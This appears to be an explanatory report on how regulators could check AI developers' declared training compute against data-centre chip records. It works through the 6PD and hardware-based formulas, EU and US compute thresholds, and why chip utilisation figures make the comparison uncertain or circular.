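# Checking Developers' Declared Training Compute Against Records From AI Chips

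## Two ways to count the compute used in training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a given rule attributes to the training of an AI model. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do, in part because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers have extra duties for a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

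Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips, usually for two to four months according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. The companies that run data centres keep records of how customers use those chips. An authority could therefore check the developer's figure (the declared compute) against one inferred from these records (the metered compute). No regulator appears to do this yet with tamper-resistant chip meters. Even with perfect records and an honest developer, the two figures would usually differ, because the declared figure starts from the model's design and the metered figure from the chips' working time.

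### Operations, tokens and chips

A modern language model is a neural network that has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, the model multiplies its input by the parameters of each layer in turn and adds up the products to predict the next token. The backward pass starts from the error in that prediction and works back to the first layer, calculating how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The training software uses these results to adjust the parameters, then repeats the process on more text, over trillions of tokens.

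Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. One such multiplication or addition is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second, so a chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the example used throughout. Its peak rate, the highest FLOP/s that Nvidia states for a given number format, is close to 10^15 when each number takes up 16 bits.

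On 18 July 2025, the European Commission published guidance on developers' duties under the AI Act, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In an annex, the Commission describes two methods of estimating training compute and lets developers choose between them.

### Counting from the model

The architecture-based estimate requires only the model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds the estimate up from a single layer. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 500 output numbers has one parameter for each input-output pair, or 500,000 in all. Each output takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer performs about one million operations per token, or two per parameter.

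The backward pass costs about twice as much. For every layer the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines the update, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. Each of these takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did. That makes four operations per parameter per token, and six for the forward and backward passes together. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is

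C ≈ 2PD + 4PD = 6PD

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the software doesn't have to work out an update for it.

D counts tokens processed, so text used twice in training counts twice. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer of a model with 2.6 billion parameters had only 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the estimate is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so its P should cover only the parameters active for a given token. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute, possibly by a large factor.

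The formula's largest omission is usually attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same text, because the compute it needs grows with the length of the text as well as with the number of parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and on much longer ones for about 5 per cent of its training, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They consider the gap of about 6 per cent small, and recommend finer formulas if developers come to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission treats a dense model as large enough for the formula when its parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input context. This condition is less helpful, because even a model with a billion parameters and a context of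 a million tokens would meet it, so it excludes almost nothing that a regulator would care about.

Two estimates of the same training run will also differ by a factor of two if one counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and the other counts them as two. Chips usually carry out the pair as a single instruction, and Epoch AI warns that some software tools count it as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they state peak rates, and the 6PD formula does too.

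### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate ignores the model and starts from the machines. It multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds for which they ran L, the peak rate of each chip H, and the average share of that peak which the chips achieved, their utilisation U:

C = N × L × H × U

Multiplying chips by seconds gives chip-seconds. Multiplying that by the peak FLOP/s per chip gives the operations the chips could have performed at full speed, and multiplying by U reduces this to the number they did perform. Records usually give chips and time already combined as chip-hours, each of which is 3,600 chip-seconds. If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to calculate each period separately and add the results. For a mixture of chip types, it uses an average peak rate weighted by the number of chips of each type.

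In another of the Commission's examples, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips in its published documentation. At a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission assumed the 50 per cent, and the estimate is proportional to it, so a utilisation of 25 per cent would halve the result.

H is also easy to get wrong, because a chip has several peak rates. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones typically doubles the rate, so anyone estimating compute must know which format the developer used and when. Chip makers' data sheets may also list a higher rate that applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which a fixed share of the parameters is zero. Ordinary training cannot reach that rate.

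Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulatory purposes. It is simple, works for any training technique, and relies on facts that developers guard less closely than a model's design or the size of its training data. However, chip-hours cover everything the chips did, so the formula cannot separate the operations that count under a rule from those that the rule excludes. The architecture-based method can assign operations to particular stages of training, but only to stages that the developer mentions. Neither method gives the exact number of operations. Erben and colleagues point out that driver settings, software optimisation and the chips' instruction sets all affect the true count.

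Comparing the two estimates is useful only if they are independent, which depends on how U is obtained. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations implied by 6PD by the number the chips could have performed at peak. Putting that value of U into the hardware formula gives 6PD again, even if the figures for P and D are wrong. An authority would need to get U from measurements, or from experience with similar runs, before it could treat agreement between the formulas as evidence.

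### What chip records exist in 2026

Reserved hours are the easiest record to obtain. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer has, how many and for how long, because they bill for them. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness and places such billing records on the top step, "currently deployable". Billing records give N × L only as an upper limit, since customers pay for idle chips as well as busy ones. They also cover one provider at a time and omit chips that a developer owns and operates itself.

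Active hours come from the monitoring software that operators use to see whether chips are working. Erben and colleagues list such logs, covering all of training, among the core evidence for a hardware-based check. They note that when several programs share a chip, the logs cannot divide its utilisation among them. They also note that some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would make a separate log for every chip unwieldy, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead. Operators already produce these logs but could edit them. Active hours also do not measure how hard a chip was working.

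Counting operations would remove the need for both H and U. The H100 already has performance counters that track floating-point operations, but engineers built them for finding faults and tuning software, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest route to metering and the weakest against a developer determined to cheat, and suggests them for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. Ansari places on-chip metering that could withstand an adversary on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take a further four years to spread widely enough.

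Signed measurements would add proof of origin. A chip can attach a digital signature to a record, which is a code that only that chip could have produced and that no longer matches if somebody alters the record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop where specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy considered chips that could verifiably report how much compute they had used. It lists protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, as an unsolved problem. The most elaborate design, FlexHEG, would put a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor the instructions and data going to the AI chip and keep a running count. Ansari rates this design, too, as requiring research and development. The H100 can already sign statements about its own firmware,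 which is useful groundwork but doesn't provide a count of operations.

Ansari's summary lists on-chip metering among the least mature mechanisms that treaty verification would need. That is fair, although the maturity scale has a lower level, "speculative", for ideas such as training runs that start only after several governments have signed their approval. If an authority attempts a check in 2026, its evidence will therefore be mostly hours of chip use. Someone will have to convert those hours into operations, and the conversion can be disputed in a way that a trustworthy count of operations could not.

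### The relation between the two figures

Once the hours have become operations, the comparison takes the form of a simple sum:

metered compute = declared compute + documented differences + residual

The documented differences are operations with both an explanation and evidence, such as a log showing that part of a run failed and that the developer left it out of the declaration. They can be positive or negative. For example, if a developer did some of the declared training on chips outside the records, the metered figure will be too low. The residual is the rest of the difference. Working through the difference item by item is called reconciliation, a term from accounting.

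The sum always balances because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The hard part is deciding which explanations have enough evidence to justify moving an amount out of the residual.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a dense model in a 16-bit format and declares its training compute using the architecture-based method. Meters in the data centre record the chip-hours reserved for the run, including time when chips were idle.

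| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters (P) | 100 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15 trillion |
| Declared compute (6PD) | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Metered time (N × L) | 8.0 million H100 chip-hours |
| Peak rate of one H100 (H) | 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Most that the metered time could hold (N × L × H) | 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP |

Ten thousand chips would accumulate eight million chip-hours in a little over a month. This equals 2.88 × 10^10 chip-seconds, and multiplying by the peak rate gives the last line of the table. That figure is a ceiling on the metered compute; calculating the metered compute itself requires a value for U. The ceiling is a little more than three times the declared compute. If the chips did only the declared training, they averaged about 32 per cent of their peak rate over the reserved hours. An auditor who has only the hours cannot tell whether this happened or whether the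 chips ran faster and also did a lot of other work.

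## What the rules ask developers to declare

The developer in that example counted only the operations that trained the final model to get 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Some rules require developers to include more operations, and others don't require a number. Anyone comparing a declaration with chip records therefore has to know which rule the developer was following.

### The European thresholds

The AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute as a first test of which models qualify. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft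 and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, reports that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models did not represent the models the Act should cover, because non-commercial groups had trained them for research.

The test is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the compute threshold may qualify if it is unusually versatile.

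The threshold of 10^25 FLOP has more legal force because it is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or security. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can change the number as technology advances, but Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

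Training compute also matters when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the second company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The second company may have no way of knowing that figure. For models with systemic risk, the fallback is then a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original developer does publish its training compute, an error in that number can change the second company's obligations.

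### What counts towards the European figure

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which in practice means the forward and backward passes of training. For models with systemic risk, and for any model whose developer must check whether it has crossed 10^25, it is the cumulative amount, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

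Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has generated, can make the two amounts differ greatly. If the data are not publicly accessible, the developer must include the forward passes that produced them in the cumulative amount, even those for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count because the developer needed them to select the ten.

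Suppose the developer in the hypothetical example had first used a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of private text. It kept the best 1 trillion, which form part of its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute that directly updated the model's parameters is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the cumulative amount is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Records of the training run would not include the text generation if the developer had done it months earlier or on other chips.

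The figure also includes the compute used to train existing models if a developer merges their parameters or starts training from the parameters of an older model. In distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, the developer may leave out the compute used to train the "parent" or teacher model. The developer must still count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private training data.

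The Commission lists several other kinds of compute that a developer may leave out:

- evaluations of the model, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- generation of synthetic data that are publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell them from other public data;
- research that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it, such as exploratory projects and failed experiments in generating data;
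- training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score the main model's outputs during training;
- recomputation, in which the chips calculate intermediate results a second time instead of storing them.

Some of these boundaries depend on what the developer did with the results. A developer that generates a large set of samples and trains on a tenth of them must count the compute used to generate the whole set, but it counts none of that compute if the experiment fails and it discards every sample. The chips perform the same operations in both cases, so an auditor would need the developer's research records to decide which rule applies. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, but don't specify whether the developer should count the passes in which those models score outputs. Under the general rule, it probably should, since the scores shape the final model.

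The exclusions are also optional. The Commission says that the excluded compute "need not be included" and that the list may change as technology develops. Two honest developers with identical models and chip records could therefore declare different amounts, for instance if one subtracted recomputation from its total and the other did not. The developer's account of its method is as important to an auditor as the declared number.

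Number formats are less of a problem because all operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer therefore cannot lower its declared compute by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, although the switch could cut the chip-hours by up to half.

### When the figure reaches the Commission

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer reached it. The developer need only believe that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. It files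 the notification through EU SEND, a document platform that the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of submissions.

A declared figure may therefore be a forecast. If the developer trains for longer than planned, the chip records will exceed the declared figure even though nobody concealed anything. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, can also raise the total after the model's release, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. An auditor has to ask what date and stage of development a figure covers, and cut off the chip records at the same point.

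Developers who expect to stay below 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify the Commission, but should monitor their compute throughout the model's life. A developer with a model slightly above the threshold has the most to gain from understating its compute, and if it does so, the Commission receives no notification and has no figure to check. To find such a case, the Commission would have to request the model's documentation or obtain chip records before it could ask about the missing notification.

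### The Model Documentation Form

The duty to keep documentation also covers models below the compute threshold for notification. It has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt if they do not pose systemic risk. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumed among the required contents.

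The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* turns these into entries with a minimum precision. The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers hand over the entries below only on request. The AI Office, which supervises these rules within the Commission, may ask only for what it strictly needs for its task. National authorities make requests through the AI Office and usually get less detail.

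| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Parameters | Total, at least two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion |
| Training data | Tokens or other units, at least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days for each type of chip, at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
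| Energy | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | The same |

The AI Office could already use these entries to make a rough check without new equipment. In the original hypothetical example, with no separately generated data, the developer would enter 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.0 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives the declared compute exactly. This check would expose an arithmetic error, but the developer probably calculated the compute from the other two entries, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

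The chip-days are more useful. Eight million H100 chip-hours are about 333,000 chip-days, which the developer may enter as 3 × 10^5. Multiplying the rounded figure by 86,400 seconds per day and the chip's peak 16-bit rate gives a maximum of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared compute is 35 per cent of this maximum, compared with 32 per cent if the hours are not rounded. An auditor who sees only the rounded entry can tell that the true number of chip-days is between 250,000 and 350,000, so the implied utilisation is between 30 and 42 per cent.

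That is precise enough to detect a large understatement, but not to settle a case near the threshold. If the developer had declared 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the same chip-days, the implied utilisation would be between 10 and 14 per cent, which would call for an explanation. But a true figure of 1.1 × 10^25 would imply between 37 and 51 per cent, which overlaps with the range for the declared 9.0 × 10^24.

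Rounding causes the largest relative errors when the first digit is low. A developer that used 150,000 chip-days can enter 2 × 10^5, which is a third too high, while one that used 149,000 can enter 1 × 10^5, which is a third too low. Their entries differ by a factor of two although their chip use differed by less than one per cent. The error is smaller when the first digit is high. For example, 85,000 chip-days become 9 × 10^4, which is only 6 per cent too high. Requiring a second significant figure seems the simplest way to make declarations easier to check. It would reduce the largest possible error to about 5 per cent, and developers would need no new information, since they must already know the number of chip-days in order to round it.

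The entries may also describe different things, which reporting more digits would not fix. The form asks the developer to state which period its training time covers, but doesn't specify whether chip-days should include idle time. The compute entry may include data generation and fine-tuning while the chip-days cover only the main run. The form also asks for the size of the training data, which may differ from the number of tokens processed. For the developer that went through its data 164 times, using that size would give a result 164 times too low. A careful auditor would look for the number of passes in the form's written description of the training process, where the sample answer happens to mention it.

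Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models need a correction because the form records total parameters, while the 6PD formula requires active ones. Developers must also describe a benchmark task of their choice and report the compute it needs in inference, which means running the finished model. This entry can help estimate the number of active parameters. Suppose a developer reports that its trillion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. Each token then takes 2 × 10^11 operations, and at two operations per parameter, about 100 billion parameters are active. This figure is approximate because attention adds operations of its own, but using it would avoid a tenfold overestimate of training compute.

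An auditor can also estimate chip-hours from the declared energy use, which is given to two significant figures. If each chip in the example, together with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts on average, eight million chip-hours would consume 11,200 megawatt-hours. The developer would enter 1.1 × 10^4, from which an auditor who knew the average power could recover 7.9 million chip-hours, compared with 7.2 million from the rounded chip-days. The weak point is the average power, because a 10 per cent error in it produces an error of about the same size in the chip-hours. Developers who don't know their energy use may estimate it from their computational resources, but the energy figure is then no longer an independent check. They may also enter "N/A" if their compute provider has not given them the information they need.

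### Laws in the United States

American rules have mostly used compute to decide which developers they cover. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 integer (whole-number) or floating-point operations to train. The reports had to cover matters such as safety tests and the protection of the finished model. The order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power, which could have given officials some of the hardware information needed to check a developer's declared compute. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

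California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, uses the same threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, developers of these models with revenues above 500 million dollars must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they make a new model available. The report has to cover details such as the model's release date and intended uses, but the law doesn't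 appear to require a FLOP figure.

The Californian definition is narrower than the European cumulative amount in at least one respect, because it mentions training the model and later changes to it, but not generating the training data. A developer that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic text for training could reasonably argue for leaving that compute out in California, but should count it under the European guidelines. The same chip records would then have to support two different totals for one model.

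New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test, which required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above 100 million dollars. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models distilled from such a model, even though they may have needed far less compute. Amendments then replaced much of the text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models the law covers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's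 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Here, too, compute seems to determine who must comply, but developers do not seem to have to report it.

Under such laws, a state has no declared amount to compare with chip records. It can only check whether a developer was right to consider itself covered or not covered, which is sometimes easier. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak rate would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. If complete records showed that a developer had used fewer H100 hours than this, all with 16-bit numbers, it could not have crossed the threshold, whatever the chips' utilisation. With 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to about 14 million hours. Above the limit, the hours alone don't establish whether the developer crossed the threshold. The records must also cover all the developer's chips, including any it rented elsewhere.

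### The industry's counting principles

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed its own conventions in an issue brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. It agrees with the Commission that developers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and leave out recomputation. The Forum's reason for leaving out recomputation is that it doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

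The Forum considers a calculation from the model's architecture more precise and often preferable, whereas Erben and colleagues recommended the hardware-based method to regulators. The Forum's version of that method is cruder, because it multiplies chip-days by peak performance without mentioning utilisation. In the hypothetical example, this would give the full ceiling of 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP. The Forum suggests such methods for initial assessments and for narrowing down the models that need closer attention. An overestimate does little harm there, since it will rarely cause a model above a threshold to be missed, but it would be badly misleading as a declared figure.

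The Forum and the Commission differ more over work that does not end up in the finished model. Developers often try several branches of a model and abandon some of them. The Forum would exclude all compute used on discarded branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission has no such blanket exclusion. It excludes experiments that helped only by teaching people something, but a discarded branch could also contribute in other ways. If it generated private training data for the final model, for example, the Commission's general rule would count at least the compute used to generate those data.

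When a system combines several separately trained models, the Forum would add up their compute if the developer joined them and then trained the result further. It would not add the compute of a chat model to that of a safety filter that runs alongside it, because the two were never trained together. Data-centre records may show only that the same customer used the same cluster for both, so the developer would have to supply evidence of which jobs belonged to which model.

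A developer may make many specialised versions of one pre-trained model, and the Forum's last principle proposes that it report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. This would spare developers paperwork, but compute spent on the other variants would appear in the chip records and not in the declaration. The European position is less clear. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of a single model's life, which suggests adding the variants together. But its general rule counts only compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and fine-tuning one version for medical questions contributes nothing to another version for writing software. Until the Commission clarifies this, a developer could defend counting the variants either together or separately.

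## Why chip-hours do not convert directly into operations

Even if a developer and an auditor agree on which operations to count, converting chip-hours into operations requires a value for utilisation, U, the least certain term in the hardware-based formula. An auditor can count chips and hours and look up a peak rate, but has to measure or estimate U. Utilisation also has several definitions, which can give very different values for the same chips.

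### Three quantities called utilisation

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is the fraction of a sampling interval in which the chip was executing kernels, the small programs that make up its work (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026). This includes time a kernel spends waiting for data. Harvard's Kempner Institute warns in its *DCGM Metrics Reference* that the figure can stay high while chips are only synchronising with one another.

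Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) and model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measure speed instead:

HFU = operations the chips perform per second ÷ their peak rate

MFU = operations the model's mathematics requires per second ÷ the chips' peak rate

Unlike MFU, HFU includes repeated work such as recomputation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, describes a model for generating images and video. Its training software reported an MFU of 26 per cent, while counters on the chips indicated 34 per cent. When the engineers added the recomputed operations to the software's count, its figure rose to 33 per cent.

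A test in *Profiling*, part of the manual for Nvidia's monitoring software, shows how the measures differ even in ideal conditions. The test program only multiplies matrices, running on an A100, the predecessor of the H100. The chip's compute engines were active about 97 per cent of the time. This measure closely matches the utilisation that tools report, according to *GPU utilization*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The tensor cores, which multiply matrices, were active for 93 per cent of clock cycles. Yet the chip performed about 253 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 81 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12, probably because its clock was running below its maximum speed.

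The European Commission's guidelines describe U only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" over the period of use, which could mean any of the three measures. MFU fits the European rule best because developers may leave out recomputation, but HFU is also defensible because they are not required to. The tool-reported figure would be badly wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example of eight million H100 chip-hours, a developer that used the 97 per cent shown by its monitoring tool would declare 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the true amount.

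U must also be averaged over the same hours that the chip records cover. Suppose the chips in that example stood idle for a tenth of the reserved time while engineers dealt with faults. The developer's software, which measures MFU only while training runs, would report 35 per cent instead of 32. Multiplying 35 per cent by all the reserved hours gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold, although the run used only 9 × 10^24.

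### What keeps chips below their peak

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations on two million inputs, or a thousand operations per number fetched. Adding the same matrices takes only one operation for every two numbers fetched, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of that step. Epoch AI notes that memory has not sped up as fast as arithmetic, which makes high utilisation harder to reach.

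Chips in a cluster must also exchange results during every training step. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model whose training on 256 H100s was unexpectedly slow. Someone had left on a debugging setting that made the software check each exchange through the servers' CPUs, which left the tensor cores idle for most of each step. Turning the setting off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. If nobody had noticed, the same training would have taken about 2.5 times as many chip-hours, and an auditor who assumed normal utilisation would have suspected a large amount of undeclared compute.

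Developers often split a large model's layers into stages held on different chips. The chips at the end of this pipeline wait for the first results to reach them, and those at the start wait for the last batch to finish. With eight stages and 24 small batches, each taking one unit of time per stage, the last batch leaves the pipeline after 31 units. Each chip works for 24 of those units, or 77 per cent of the time. Dividing the work into 56 batches would raise this to 89 per cent.

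Chips usually have to finish a step together before the software updates the parameters, so one slow chip delays the rest. If one chip takes 10 per cent longer than the others, the whole group loses about 9 per cent of its utilisation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, list overheating and partial faults among the causes of such losses, though their paper also promotes their company's own unit for metering compute.

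Even healthy chips slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1,352 million cycles per second. Nvidia bases the chip's peak rate on 1,830 million, so at the measured speed an H100 could not exceed 74 per cent of its peak, however good the software was.

### Utilisation in practice

Erben and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range of MFU for language models, a range that comes from Epoch AI's 2022 guide. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute compiles its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs spread over many chips.

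Pedersen and colleagues report lower figures from more recent measurements. They treat an MFU of 35 to 50 per cent as healthy, but a two-week review of large clusters inside Nvidia found an average of about 20 per cent. The mean was 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points, in a separate set of 608 jobs run on H100s between late August and early September 2025. The largest of these jobs, on 5,888 chips, averaged 14 per cent. An internal research group ran these jobs and probably tuned many of them less carefully than a company would tune the training of its main product. Published figures have the opposite bias, because developers are more likely to publicise efficient runs.

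Older figures span a similar range. Epoch AI's guide cites an estimate of 25 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 43 to 52 per cent for a system that researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft built to maximise utilisation. It also mentions up to 62 per cent for a Google system. Utilisation has not clearly risen with faster chips, because it is measured relative to the chips' own peak.

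The Commission's assumption of 50 per cent is therefore at the high end, and one of its examples suggests that it can be far too high. The model with 370,000 H100 hours had only about one billion parameters, so by the 6PD formula it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. None of the Commission's other examples used more than 36 trillion. If this model also used 36 trillion, its training compute was about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and its utilisation was 16 per cent. The hours may also have included other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. The Commission does not give the token count, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

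### How a developer's own MFU defeats the check

To avoid guessing, an auditor could ask the developer for its measured MFU. Erben and colleagues include MFU in the core evidence for a hardware-based check. However, training software normally gets the numerator of MFU from the model's design. If the whole cluster processes R tokens per second, then

MFU = 6P × R ÷ (N × H)

Putting this into the hardware-based formula gives

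C = N × L × H × MFU = 6P × R × L = 6PD

because tokens per second multiplied by seconds is the number of tokens. The number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, so the result contains almost no information about the hardware. At best, the calculation tests whether the developer's logs of speed and time fit its token count. It cannot expose a wrong figure for P.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical example had really trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but reported 15 trillion. If it calculated its MFU from the reported number, it would get 32 per cent. The auditor would multiply this by the ceiling of 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP and get 9 × 10^24, which matches the false declaration. The true MFU was 42 per cent, but the auditor could have found this only with a measurement that did not depend on the developer's token count.

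The check misses honest mistakes in the same way. Pedersen and colleagues examined a job on 288 chips that reported an MFU of 54 per cent, apparently one of the best on Nvidia's clusters. Counters on the chips measured 26 per cent. The job was training a mixture-of-experts model that compressed its data before passing them to the experts (the parts of the model that it uses selectively). The software had calculated the experts' work as if the data were still full size, which made its count of operations about three times too high. A declaration based on that count would have been too high by the same factor, and the developer's MFU would have matched it.

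*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for comparing training systems, shows how missing information can cause such errors. For GPU jobs, its tool reads the model's design from a description that accompanies the job and estimates the operations per token from the number of active parameters. If the description omits that number, the tool uses the total number of parameters, which could inflate MFU severalfold for a mixture-of-experts model.

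The circularity also weakens some evidence that the two methods agree. Erben and colleagues report that architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If some of those developers derived their utilisation from 6PD, part of this agreement results from using the same formula twice. Erben and colleagues also recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This is sensible when the estimates are independent, but when both come from 6PD, their mean equals the 6PD estimate.

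### Independent sources for U

Counters on the chips are the most direct alternative. Pedersen and colleagues use two that Nvidia's monitoring software already exposes, and combine them as follows:

utilisation = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The share of active cycles shows how much work the chip does per cycle compared with its maximum, and the clock ratio adjusts for the clock running below its peak speed. Both terms can be calculated without knowing the number of parameters or tokens. The method does not count arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplications make up about 99.8 per cent of the operations in a typical language model layer.

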